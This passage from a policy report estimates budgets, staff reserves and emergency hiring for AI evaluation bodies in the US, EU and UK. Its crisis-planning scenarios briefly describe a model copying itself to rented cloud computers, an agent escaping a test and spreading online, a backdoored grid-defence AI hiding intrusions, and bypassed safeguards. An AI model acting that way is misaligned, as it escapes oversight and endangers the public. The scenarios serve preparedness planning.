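The America First Policy Institute proposed $50 million to $100 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill to write the centre into law, expects the centre to need close to $100 million, according to FedScoop. These figures agree with IFP's but add little evidence, since neither comes with a task-by-task calculation. The America First Policy Institute relies partly on a chart of total funding for similar institutes that lists $36 million for Canada and $30 million for the American centre. Canada's money covers five years, or about $7 million a year,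 so the American centre gets more each year.

The White House's request of about $27 million for fiscal 2027 is the closest thing to an official estimate, and it nearly matches IFP's limited version. The administration wanted to cut NIST's laboratories overall, so it had little reason to exaggerate the centre's needs. But it prepared the request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out, and a budget request shows what an administration is willing to spend rather than what every assigned task would cost. A Congressional Budget Office estimate would not show that either, because the office normally assumes that Congress will spend whatever a bill authorises.

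METR is the basis for a lower estimate. Gardhouse and colleagues say it has 30 staff and that its evaluations are almost entirely about the risks of AI agents. They use the number to argue that the EU AI Office, with a much wider job, has too few people, but it also shows how much a small organisation can do if its job is narrow. Thirty people at the middle of METR's technical pay range, with IFP's allowance for running costs, would cost about $15 million a year. A government body of this kind could examine a few leading developers closely, but would have nobody to test for biological dangers or write standards.

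### Comparing with other bodies

IFP argues that $84 million is modest by comparing it with $850 million, its estimate of what the US would spend if it matched Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. That estimate is probably more than double the correct figure. It would be right only if Britain spent about £160 million a year. IFP doesn't propose spending $850 million, which at its assumed cost per person would pay for nearly 1,900 people, about ten times as many as its list of tasks requires.

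European proposals usually count staff rather than money. In *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, called for more than 200 people in the two units that implement it by the end of 2025. He noted that only about 30 people were then doing this work. He took the figure of 200 from the Commission's staffing target for enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. He also pointed out that Britain's institute had more than 150 staff and no law to implement.

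The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models proposed 100 people for the safety unit and 200 for the whole Act, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. Christoph (2026) reports in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that Pour Demain, a European think tank, recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

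The Commission's own figures are lower. In November 2025 it planned to hire 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under supervision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). By July 2026 the planned increase was 38 (Fortune, 2026). The planned total of about 111 people in the two enforcement units is 69% of Pour Demain's figure and little more than half of Voss's.

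The Office's work has grown. Christoph explains that an amendment to the AI Act gives the Office sole authority over AI systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models, and over AI that is part of very large online platforms. Voss chose the figure of 200 before the Commission proposed this change.

### Staff per supervised company

Whether these numbers are generous depends on how many companies the Office supervises, which is unclear. Gardhouse and colleagues found 24 signatories to the code of practice in 2026, and Transformer counted 27 in September 2025. The code is voluntary, so the Office also supervises companies that haven't signed it. In August 2026 it demanded information from more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data or joined its informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU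 AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If few of these had signed the code, the Office supervises at least 50 companies.

Most providers don't build frontier models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, argues that regulators should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The safety unit had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If they were divided evenly among five companies, about seven people would oversee each one.

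The table compares these ratios with those of two American supervisors. The NRC, the nuclear regulator, requested funding for about 2,900 full-time-equivalent staff in fiscal 2025 and oversees 54 nuclear power plants.

| Supervisor | Staff | Companies or plants | Staff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement units, August 2026, all providers | 71 | At least 50 (estimate) | 1.4 or fewer |
| EU enforcement units, August 2026, signatories only | 71 | 24 | 3 |
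| The same units after hiring in 2027 | About 111 | 24 | 4.6 |
| Pour Demain's proposal | 160 | 24 | 6.7 |
| Voss's proposal | 200 | 24 | 8.3 |
| EU safety unit, frontier developers only | 36 | 5 (assumed) | 7 |
| FAA office overseeing Boeing, 2019 | About 45 | 1 | 45 |
| NRC | About 2,900 | 54 | 54 |

The NRC's ratio of 54 staff per plant is too high for a fair comparison because its staff also regulate nuclear fuel, waste and medical materials. If half of them worked on power plants, there would still be 27 per plant. With 27 to 54 staff for each of the 24 signatories, the EU would have about 650 to 1,300 staff. The same ratios for five frontier developers would mean 135 to 270 staff, a range that includes both Pour Demain's and Voss's proposals.

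High ratios don't guarantee good oversight either. The FAA had 45 people for one manufacturer and still didn't understand the software behind the 737 MAX crashes. In the late 1980s, a single American thrift supervisor could handle up to three institutions. The number of staff needed to supervise a company depends on how complicated its products are and how much of the company's work the supervisor repeats. Ratios from other industries can show that the EU's staffing is thin, but not how many people would be enough.

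### Different jobs, different budgets

The estimates differ mostly because they cover different work. The White House priced rapid tests of frontier models, studies of Chinese models, and assessments of AI progress. IFP's $84 million also covers international standards, work with intelligence agencies, and help for industry. The $850 million doesn't correspond to any list of tasks. The European figures cover legal enforcement, including copyright and training data, which an American evaluation body doesn't handle.

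Pay adds to the difference. Senior technical staff at the EU AI Office earn $52,000 to $109,000, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. At those salaries, Pour Demain's 160 people would cost roughly $15 million to $31 million a year, including IFP's allowance for running costs. At the American rate of $350,000 each, they would cost $56 million. Pour Demain's proposal to more than double the staff of the EU's enforcement units could therefore cost about as much as IFP's limited American centre, provided the Office could fill the posts at EU salaries.

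Task-based evidence suggests that a US body that does little more than test the leading models would need about $15 million to $30 million a year. Doing everything in the Action Plan would probably cost between $75 million and $150 million. Justifying a budget of several hundred million would require a longer list of tasks than anyone has yet set out, or a reason to pay for people and computers that routine work doesn't use.

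## How much spare capacity should be kept for an emergency that may not come?

A body with just enough staff for its routine work can respond to an emergency only by dropping something else. Extra staff avoid this problem, but they cost money every year, and the emergency may never come. Hospitals and electricity grids face the same choice, and economists have simple models for it. For AI, most of the inputs to these models are guesses, so the examples below are illustrative except where they come from a named source. The models are still useful for finding which guesses most affect the result.

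### How busy should testers be?

Suppose one team tests AI models one at a time, in the order they arrive. The models arrive at random, and some tests take longer than others. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average wait before a test starts is

W = T × u ÷ (1 − u)

where T is the average length of a test and u is the share of time the team is busy. If tests take two weeks, a model waits 2 weeks on average when the team is busy half the time, 8 weeks at 80% and 38 weeks at 95%. Going from 80% to 95% gets about a fifth more work out of the team but makes models wait nearly five times as long.

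The delay comes from irregular arrivals and varying test lengths. If models arrived at fixed intervals and every test took exactly two weeks, no model would have to wait as long as the team had spare capacity. A more general formula multiplies W by (a + s) ÷ 2, where a measures how irregular the arrivals are and s measures how much the tests vary in length. Both equal 1 in the simple queueing model. AI developers often release models close together, and if this raised a to 3, the average wait would double.

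In practice, no developer would hold back a model for 38 weeks, so an overloaded evaluation body would test some models less thoroughly and skip others. It could still look punctual to outsiders, because the shallower tests would finish on time.

A team can also put urgent jobs ahead of routine tests. If it finishes its current test first, an urgent job waits about u × T, which is 1.6 weeks when u is 80%. If it stops the current test at once, the urgent job doesn't wait at all. A rule that lets managers interrupt routine tests therefore costs almost nothing and can replace much of the spare capacity needed in a short emergency. It works less well in a long emergency, when postponed tests pile up, or when several urgent jobs arrive together. GPT-5.5 came within weeks of Claude Mythos Preview, so a team that had postponed all its other work to test Mythos Preview might still have been busy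 when GPT-5.5 arrived.

Hospitals have studied this problem for decades, and many try to keep average bed occupancy below 85%. *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices* reports that Sweden's health and welfare board sets that target for unplanned care but allows 95% for planned care, which hospitals can postpone. The paper also notes that researchers dispute the ideal rate.

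An evaluation body should not copy the 85% figure. *A New Approach for Understanding International Hospital Bed Numbers* explains that people often justify it with a simulation of a single pool of 200 beds. In that simulation, patients began to have trouble getting a bed at 80% to 85% occupancy, and crises appeared at around 90%. The result depends on the size of the pool. The paper calculates that only about one patient in a thousand would be turned away from a pool of 200 beds at 83% occupancy.

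Small units need proportionally more spare capacity. *Reducing the length of postnatal hospital stay* points out that a maternity ward with an average of 20 admissions a day is very unlikely to get 30, while a ward with an average of 6 will often get 9 or more. An evaluation body is smaller still. If it had five teams that could all do the same work and each was busy 80% of the time, there would be a 55% chance that all five were occupied when an emergency arose. If each was busy 50% of the time, the chance would be 13%.

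Adding a fixed percentage to average demand can also leave too little spare capacity. *A modelling tool for capacity planning in acute and community stroke services* found that even adding 30% to 40% to average occupancy left too few beds to cope with changes in demand at the hospital it studied. For a body with only a few teams, it would be more sensible to commit about half of the testers' time to work with fixed deadlines than to aim for 85%.

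### How many people should be in reserve?

The queueing formula assumes that the team already exists. To decide how many people to add, economists use a model about a newspaper seller, who loses sales by ordering too few papers and wastes money by ordering too many. Applied to staff, the rule is to keep adding people until

p = c ÷ L

where p is the chance that an emergency during the year will require the next person, c is what that person costs per year, and L is the loss if the person is missing. With IFP's figure of $350,000 per post and a loss of $35 million, the body should stop hiring when p falls to 1%.

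The table applies the rule to an invented set of probabilities.

| Person in reserve | Chance that an emergency requires this many | Smallest loss that justifies the post |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 20% | $1.75 million |
| 20th | 5% | $7 million |
| 30th | 1% | $35 million |
| 40th | 0.2% | $175 million |

The loss in the last column is only the harm this one extra person would have prevented, which may be a tiny part of the total harm from the crisis. The rule also leaves some chance of a shortage, because a reserve large enough for every imaginable emergency would include people who cost more than they are likely to save.

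Britain uses the same reasoning to decide how much spare electricity generation to pay for. The UK government's *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013) divides the yearly cost of a new power plant by the value customers place on electricity they don't receive. A plant cost £47.18 a year for each kilowatt of capacity, and customers valued the lost electricity at £16.95 per kilowatt-hour. The result is 2.78 hours a year in which planners expect supply to fall short of demand. The government rounded this to 3 hours in *The Electricity Capacity Regulations 2014*.

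To value lost power, consultants asked households and small businesses how much money they would accept to put up with an outage. Even with this survey and well-known construction costs, plausible inputs gave standards ranging from 0.9 to 6.4 hours. Two consultancies, LCP Delta and Frontier Economics, later reviewed the standard for the government and warned that 3 hours might not reflect the new risks of a power system without carbon emissions.

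Nobody can survey the public about the value of a missing AI evaluator. If the plausible loss from being one evaluator short ranges from $3.5 million to $350 million, the reserve should stop growing when the chance of needing the next person falls to 10% at the low estimate or 0.1% at the high one. In the invented example, the right reserve could be fewer than 20 people or more than 40. The model is more useful for comparing posts. A specialist whose absence would stop the whole response is worth keeping even if the chance of needing one is small, while an additional general analyst may not be.

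### When does the whole budget pay for itself?

A third calculation tests a total budget. It breaks even when

d = C ÷ L

where C is the yearly cost, L is the loss from a catastrophe and d is how much the spending must reduce the yearly chance of that catastrophe. At $84 million, IFP's estimate for all the work assigned to the American centre, and a loss of $100 billion, d is 0.084 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,200.

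How hard it is to break even depends on how large the danger was to begin with. If the yearly chance of such a catastrophe is 1%, the centre has to remove about a twelfth of it. If the chance is 0.05%, the centre could not break even on this danger alone, even by preventing every case. A test result also has to be acted on by a developer or an agency before it lowers the risk.

Breaking even overall also doesn't justify every part of the budget. IFP's limited version of the centre would cost $26 million. To break even, the additional $58 million for the bigger version has to reduce the risk by a further 0.058 points, which it may not do if the limited centre already runs the most important tests. Supporters of a bigger centre can fairly reply that this calculation leaves out other benefits of the additional work, such as better standards.

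### Where these models fail

Even planners with excellent records struggle to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) studied a programme that would keep enough vaccine factories and supplies ready to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months. The programme would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards. They estimated it would be worth over $500 billion more than waiting for a pandemic before investing.

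A pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19 has about a 1% chance of starting in any year, according to an estimate based on a list of 476 significant epidemics since 1600, 271 of which have data on deaths and duration. AI has no comparable record, so a planner could copy every other step of the calculation but would have to assume the annual probability of a crisis.

The largest possible losses are a separate problem because they can dominate the average. Glennerster and colleagues model the severity of epidemics with a formula in which very severe epidemics are so common relative to mild ones that the average is infinite unless someone sets a maximum. They set it at 17.8 deaths a year per thousand people, based on the highest credible estimate for the 1918 influenza. Allowing for anything up to human extinction would have given about 3.5 times as many expected deaths, and four centuries of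 data are not enough to determine where the maximum should be.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied this kind of reasoning to the possibility that AI kills everyone. American agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. The case for spending therefore depends mainly on whether the spending works. In Jones's model, it is best to spend nothing if

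e × T × B < 1

where e is the share of the reducible risk that one year's entire economic output would remove, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and B is the value of the lives that could be saved, measured in years of output. Jones's starting values are 0.5, 10 and about 0.6, which multiply to 3, so large spending is worthwhile. If the spending were five times less effective, the result would be 0.6, and the best budget would be zero.

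Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in 33.1% of the simulations and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%.

For the United States, 1% of GDP is roughly $300 billion. Every budget proposed for the American centre, from $10 million to $850 million, falls in the narrow range that the model almost never recommends. The model supports the view that society as a whole may be spending far too little on AI risk, if the spending works. It cannot help a government choose between $26 million and $84 million for one evaluation body, and it doesn't estimate how much such a body would reduce the risk.

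The models also treat staff as interchangeable. When five teams share one queue and are busy 80% of the time, a two-week test waits only 1.1 weeks on average to start. If each team can test for only one danger and has its own queue, the average wait goes back to 8 weeks. A biologist can't usually take over a hacking test, so a body made up of specialists needs more spare people than one of the same size whose staff can cover for each other. The newspaper model has a similar weakness because it values each extra person separately, although hacking experts may be unable to start until someone has set up a secure computer for them.

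### Several catastrophes at once

The break-even calculation considers one danger in isolation. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* how this can mislead a society that faces several. In their simplest example, two disasters are certain to strike, and each will halve consumption. People would give up as much as 40% of their consumption, now and later, to prevent either one. Preventing each costs 35%, so each project looks worthwhile on its own.

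Preventing both disasters, however, is worth only 60% of income rather than 80%, because each further cut hurts more when people have already given up a large part of their income. After paying the full 40% for one project, a person has 60% left. The second project is worth another 20 points, or a third of what remains, which is slightly less than the 35% it costs, so the society does best if it prevents one disaster and accepts the other.

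For any number of dangers, Martin and Pindyck recommend choosing the group of projects that makes this score as large as possible:

score = (1 + sum of the benefits B) ÷ (product of (1 + K) for each project)

B is the benefit of preventing one catastrophe and K is the cost, both measured by their effect on people's wellbeing. Across several projects, the benefits add but the costs multiply, so each large project makes the next one harder to justify.

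Dealing with the worst danger first can therefore be a mistake. Suppose one catastrophe has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and two others each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. Preventing only the first scores 1.33, preventing all three scores 1.37, and preventing only the two smaller ones scores 1.41. Martin and Pindyck also tried rough figures for seven real dangers, including a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism and floods. Each danger was worth preventing on its own, but depending on how much people dislike large losses, the best choice was to prevent only four or five. They describe many of the inputs as speculative.

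This argument applies when projects are large enough, individually or together, to change how much a society consumes. A budget of $84 million is about 0.0003% of American GDP, so the argument is no reason to refuse it. The argument would matter a great deal for a proposal to spend 8% of GDP on AI, because the same taxpayers might also have to pay for protection against pandemics and climate change.

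Martin and Pindyck judge a policy that reduces several risks by the total harm it prevents. Suppose a secure computing facility costs $10 million a year and provides $4 million of benefit each to work on hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Three separate budget reviews would each reject it, because each would compare the full cost with only $4 million of benefit, although the total benefit is $12 million. Governments should therefore value an evaluation body's shared staff and equipment by their combined benefit across all the dangers they help with.

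### Planning for what a government must be able to do

Planners call a situation deeply uncertain when people can't agree on the probabilities or on how to calculate them. They can then look for choices that work acceptably in many futures, rather than the best choice for the most likely one, and revise those choices when conditions change. Dutch flood planners and the American military use versions of this approach. Mengesha and colleagues followed it in their pilot of capability-based planning for AI, published in August 2026.

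The researchers began with four kinds of danger: loss of control, AI-enabled concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each kind, they chose three features with two possible values each, such as whether somebody intended the harm and whether few or many people had access to the AI ability. They looked for scenarios across all eight combinations of these features, and preferred the more severe one where several fitted. This makes it harder to fill the list with variations on one familiar attack. The finished library has just under 30 scenarios.

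They then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off a model already in use. In one possible scenario, an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Planners can work out who would notice, which agency would be responsible and what legal power could make the cloud company shut the model down, even if they have no idea how likely it is.

For each capability in each scenario, raters decide whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could put it together in time without preparing, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score from 1 to 3 how much the capability would help and how much it would harm others. Governments can then apply different rules to the same ratings, depending on their priorities.

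| Rule | The capability counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | helps at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | helps at least partly and has no substitute in a scenario that threatens human existence |

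Of the 13 capabilities that the pilot rated, mobilising a country's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, which mobilising institutions met in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for cutting off models in use, the highest share. Coordination seems to help in almost any crisis but rarely to end one without other measures. If the rankings hold up, governments could start on coordination before they agree on probabilities or on how cautious to be.

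The finding fits the events of April 2026, when CISA waited two months for access to Mythos Preview. But the rating method may favour coordination, because Mengesha and colleagues told raters to assume that the measures each capability passes work to were already in place. Coordination achieves little if nobody can do the work it organises. The researchers themselves put little weight on the exact ranking.

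In the most demanding loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so the absence of any one of them could ruin the response. Funding only 11 of the 12 might achieve almost nothing, which the newspaper model does not account for. If each of the 12 had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, all of them would work only 28% of the time. Biological scenarios had far fewer indispensable capabilities, so partial investment is more likely to help there.

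Planning for scenarios that threaten human existence added few capabilities, though some could cause great harm if a government misused them. The only ones that appeared solely in those scenarios were ways to cut off computing power, models, deployed systems or infrastructure.

Capability-based planning can help a government decide what to prepare first, but not how much of it to buy. The pilot contains no costs or staff numbers, and it does not measure what any particular government already has or cover when to invest in a capability. A government would still need something like the queueing model to decide how large a team should be.

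The method doesn't use explicit probabilities, but it still depends on judgement about which dangers matter. Because every scenario counts equally, adding more scenarios about hacking would move capabilities for hacking up the list. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios fit very rapid AI progress better than slow progress. A full version would be a large task because each complete set of ratings would cover more than 1,800 pairs of capability and scenario. They tried using language models as raters, but recommend checking them against human experts first.

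### What should people on standby do?

Spare staff can do useful work as long as they can drop it the same day, such as building new tests or retesting older models with better tools. Testing a model before a fixed release date doesn't qualify, because the developer may not wait. In the queueing formula, only work that the team cannot interrupt counts as busy time, so u is only 50% for testers who spend half their working week on urgent releases and half on building tests.

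Giving reserve staff useful work in quiet years also makes the reserve cheaper. If a person who costs $350,000 does useful work worth $250,000 in a quiet year, keeping that person available costs a net $100,000. With a possible loss of $35 million, it then makes sense to add people until the chance of needing the next one falls to about 0.3%, instead of 1%.

Some of the best work to do between crises costs little. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking which contacts at AI developers, suppliers and foreign regulators would take part in a response. Contacts go out of date quickly. After CISA's staff cuts, some companies no longer knew whom to call there. Staff on standby could call each contact every few months and find a new one wherever someone has left.

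They can also keep the scenarios current. The United States kept using national planning scenarios from the mid-2000s long after the threats had changed. Mengesha and colleagues propose reviewing the AI scenarios whenever agreed warning signs appear. Allies could share the work, since scenarios based on published sources contain no secret intelligence.

Cross-training would solve part of the specialist problem. In a few quiet months, a hacking expert could learn to set up the computers, run the automated tests and check the transcripts, while a biologist handles the questions that need a biologist's expertise. The more tasks people can share, the further the wait falls from the 8 weeks of separate queues towards the 1.1 weeks of a common one.

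The main danger is that managers gradually commit this flexible time to new work. Each promise to another agency may be reasonable, but together they can use up the reserve without anyone deciding to give it up. A body could prevent this by limiting the share of testers' time it assigns to work with deadlines and reporting that share to its funders.

The extra cost depends on how much of the body's work can be paused. If every task in IFP's $84 million version of the American centre had a strict deadline, keeping 20% of its capacity free would raise the budget to about $105 million. But 70 of the centre's 184 posts would be for developing tests and standards, and much of that work could stop for a few weeks. A centre of that size might therefore need little extra money for a reserve. The present centre, with a few dozen people and about $10 million a year, has far fewer people it could reassign.

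## How quickly can experts be hired once an emergency has begun?

A body whose spare staff are all busy has to bring in people from outside. In a capability crisis it would have days or weeks to do this, but governments usually take months to hire an AI expert and sometimes more than a year.

### Brussels and London

The EU AI Office opened in June 2024 without a head for its AI safety unit, and the post stayed vacant for 18 months. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that the Commission had chosen Delescluse, an official with two decades of experience in digital policy. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but had not worked directly on AI safety, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

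The Office also needed a lead scientific adviser to guide its testing of general-purpose models. *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that by October 2024 the Commission had found nobody suitable among EU staff and had opened the search to outsiders. Applications closed that December. The Commission was still recruiting in May 2025, according to Euronews (2025), and the post remained vacant at the end of that year.

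Pay was part of the problem. In 2025 the Office advertised lightly taxed salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000 a year, while technical staff at the leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million, according to Transformer. The Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to offer more. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

Staff must also be EU citizens, which rules out most of the world's AI researchers. Officials face some pressure to balance nationalities within the EU, too. In a December 2025 vacancy notice, the European Commission (2025) encouraged applicants from 15 underrepresented countries, including Germany and Poland, but promised to recruit strictly on merit. The citizenship rule is therefore probably the bigger obstacle.

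The Office was still recruiting after its enforcement powers began in August 2026. In a call open until 8 September, the European Commission (2026) offered contracts in Brussels that last one year at first and six at most. That is a weak offer to somebody who would have to move and give up a better-paid job. A New York Times investigation from late September found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement of the AI Act, according to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

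Britain hired much faster in 2023 than the EU AI Office did after it opened. In the spring the government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million, and in June it appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. Less than three months later, the Taskforce's members had more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces*. The Taskforce became UK AISI that November. The EU AI Office had filled neither of its two leading posts more than 100 days after it opened.

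Hogarth told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed the British body from much of the usual government bureaucracy. UK AISI can pay more than the ordinary civil service, and its 2025 adverts offered technical staff £65,000 to £145,000, part of it as a special allowance. It can also hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. The Taskforce had no law to enforce, so it could concentrate on finding researchers.

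The Taskforce is good evidence that a government can build a small expert team within a few months when the prime minister wants one, but much weaker evidence that it could do so during a crisis. The team's fifty years of combined experience may mean only about ten people, and even three months would be too slow in an emergency. Hiring has also become harder to sustain. UK AISI's technical team seems to have grown only slowly since August 2025, although this may reflect its budget as much as a shortage of candidates.

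Governments also recruit from each other. At least two people left the EU AI Office for UK AISI in 2025, and one of the Office's early safety experts had come from UK AISI. If several governments tried to expand at once in an emergency, some of their new hires would come from each other's staff.

### Bringing outsiders into the American government

The American government has too few AI security experts of its own for a national crisis and cannot bring in others quickly enough, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 report by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, written partly at the Institute for Law & AI. The report draws on interviews with officials and outside specialists, and examines how the government could borrow experts for a few days, weeks or months. It favours temporary help partly because hundreds of permanent specialists would cost too much, and partly because people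 at AI companies know the newest models best.

The report describes seven crises that could plausibly occur within two to five years:

- A company's model works out secret details of American spy satellites from public information.
- A military warning system raises false alarms and skips the required human checks.
- A foreign state activates a hidden flaw in an AI system that protects the power grid.
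- An American spying agent escapes from a test and copies itself across the internet.
- Hackers steal and publish the weights of a model that is good at biological design.
- Somebody gets around a model's safeguards and uses it to create a new pathogen.
- A drug company's AI agent designs a poison and tries to get it into a reservoir.

In the power grid case, operators notice odd fluctuations, but the AI system reports no problems and has stopped flagging a type of intrusion it used to catch. Leaving it running may help the attackers, but switching it off would remove the operators' automatic defences. Outside experts would search its logs and training history for tampering, look for the signal that triggers the flaw, and check whether other systems have the same flaw. This work would require six of the eight kinds of expertise that O'Brien and colleagues list, while the stolen weights case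 would require only two.

The scenarios are useful for deciding whom to recruit. They cannot show how often a government would need outside help, because O'Brien and colleagues chose only crises in which such help would make a substantial difference.

American agencies already have several legal ways to bring people in. All those in the table avoid the public advertising and competitive ranking that slow ordinary federal hiring, except new contracts, which usually require competition.

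| Route | Who can come | Usual time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | 3 to 6 months, sometimes a year | Excludes companies; the lender can recall the person at any time |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone | Possibly short, but needs internal review | Cannot do regular employees' work; pay capped at about $163,000 a year |
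| "Critical hiring need" appointment | Anyone | Normally weeks or months, perhaps days in a crisis | 60 days in any 12 months |
| Order under an existing flexible contract | Contractors' staff | Weeks, or up to two months | The contract itself takes months to set up |

The law on staff loans excludes the companies that employ most of the experts. It does let the lending employer keep paying the person's salary, so the government could get a university researcher almost free. The short "critical need" appointment looks most useful in an emergency because it is open to company staff and involves few steps. But 60 days may be too short for a long crisis, and the appointment does not speed up security clearance.

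### Clearances and conflicts of interest

A Secret clearance typically takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Investigators have to interview the applicant's relatives, colleagues and neighbours. Agencies treat past drug use differently, and some take weeks or months to accept a clearance that another agency has granted. An interim clearance can save several months, but some agencies restrict it so heavily that its holder can do little useful work.

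Only American citizens can get a full security clearance. In 2022, foreigners earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded, so the rule excludes a large share of the AI experts trained in the country. An agency could still ask foreign experts to work on unclassified parts of a problem, such as testing a published model, if it had separated those parts beforehand.

Conflict-of-interest rules mainly affect people from companies, who are often paid partly in shares. Federal criminal law bars government employees from working on a matter that would directly affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. An OpenAI engineer would therefore normally need a waiver to help the government investigate an OpenAI model, even if they knew the model best. A rival's engineer might have less to lose but could gain access to a competitor's secrets.

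Agencies can ease some of these rules by making a recruit a "special government employee", who serves no more than 130 days a year and can keep an outside salary. The recruit still may not work on matters that affect their own finances. Most of the rules on individuals do not apply to contractors, but agencies must still make sure that contractors' firms do not gain an unfair advantage. These restrictions slow down hiring, but without them an AI company's employees could help decide whether the government should restrict their employer's product.

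### What nine months would mean

Suppose an agency begins looking for a hacking expert on the day a dangerous model appears. If hiring takes three months and a Top Secret clearance takes another six, the recruit starts after nine months. Both are near the short end of the usual range. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months for task length still holds, the number of doublings is 9 ÷ 3.6 = 2.5, and the length of tasks that AI models can complete will have grown by a factor of

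2^2.5 ≈ 5.7

The table applies the same formula to other delays.

| Delay | What it could represent | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | Calling up somebody already hired and cleared (assumed) | 1.1 times |
| 2 months | A slow order under an existing contract | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | Hiring and clearance at the same time | 3.2 times |
| 9 months | Three months' hiring, then six months' clearance | 5.7 times |
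| 18 months | Six months' hiring, then a year's clearance | 32 times |

The recruit's knowledge would not be out of date by the same factor, since someone who works at an AI company while waiting keeps learning. But the job would have changed, because the model that caused the alarm would no longer be among the best, and by then anyone might be able to download one with similar abilities. The calculation applies best to hacking and other software work.

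Running security clearance and hiring at the same time would help, but only people who had already completed both could arrive in time for a crisis that lasts weeks.

### A reserve of outside experts

O'Brien and colleagues propose a National AI Reserve Corps. Experts from companies, universities and non-profits would get clearances in advance and keep their normal jobs until the government called them. They would serve as special government employees, with job protections like those of military reservists, and train together perhaps twice a year. Some exercises could take place alongside the big AI conferences, which many of the experts already attend.

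The corps would need to be part of an existing agency or a White House office. The Department of Homeland Security has experience with emergencies, but researchers at AI companies said they would be less willing to work there. The Department of Energy has more scientists, but responding to emergencies is not its main job. CAISI understood the technology but had just over 20 staff at the time and already had too much to do. A White House office would attract good people, but the next president might close it.

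The report gives no cost, but a rough estimate suggests that the corps would be cheap, at about $5 million a year, half of what the American centre now receives. Ten days of training a year for 200 reservists, paid at the $163,000 rate, would cost about $1.3 million, and an office of ten people would cost $3.5 million a year at IFP's rate. The total excludes travel, the exercises, and a one-time cost of at least $1 million for clearances.

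It is less certain that the reservists would come. A company whose own model is involved in the crisis will want its best people working on the problem. Universities might also refuse to let several researchers leave at once. Former officials warned O'Brien and colleagues that civilian reserves are especially prone to confusion over who is in charge, which is why the proposal includes so much joint training.

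### The disaster agency's reserve

FEMA, the American disaster agency, has relied on reserves for decades. Besides permanent staff, it employs on-call reservists, temporary full-time response staff and local people hired for a particular disaster. In a very large disaster, volunteers from other federal agencies can join them.

In autumn 2024, Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck less than two weeks apart. FEMA deployed a record 13,500 employees, but some were not fully trained. *FEMA Workforce* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit, reports that by November only 4% of the agency's main field workforce was available for another disaster. The figure was low partly because staff were already deployed, as intended. But FEMA had also been about 35% short of its staffing targets at the start of fiscal 2022, well before the hurricanes. When floods killed more than 130 people in Texas in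 July 2025, 15% of the field workforce was available.

The reserve then shrank as more than 4,300 people left FEMA in fiscal 2025, 55% more than the year before. The agency let some response workers' contracts lapse and had lost 58 of its roughly 100 senior executives by January 2026, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In late 2025 it proposed a workforce of 11,383, although its own offices had recommended 23,000, according to NOTUS's *FEMA Cut Staff Without Planning for Future Work, Watchdog Says*. GAO found that FEMA had not based its cuts on any analysis of how many people it needed.

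FEMA's experience supports having a reserve, since the agency could hardly have sent 13,500 people without one. It also suggests that an AI reserve should be big enough for two emergencies at once, since powerful models can also arrive within weeks of each other. An AI reserve might be even easier to neglect than FEMA's. FEMA was working on 1,079 open disaster declarations in June 2026, so it regularly finds out who is missing or untrained. An AI reserve might go years before its first deployment, and until then it could only find out through exercises whether its members would still respond when called.

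### Can AI systems replace scarce staff?

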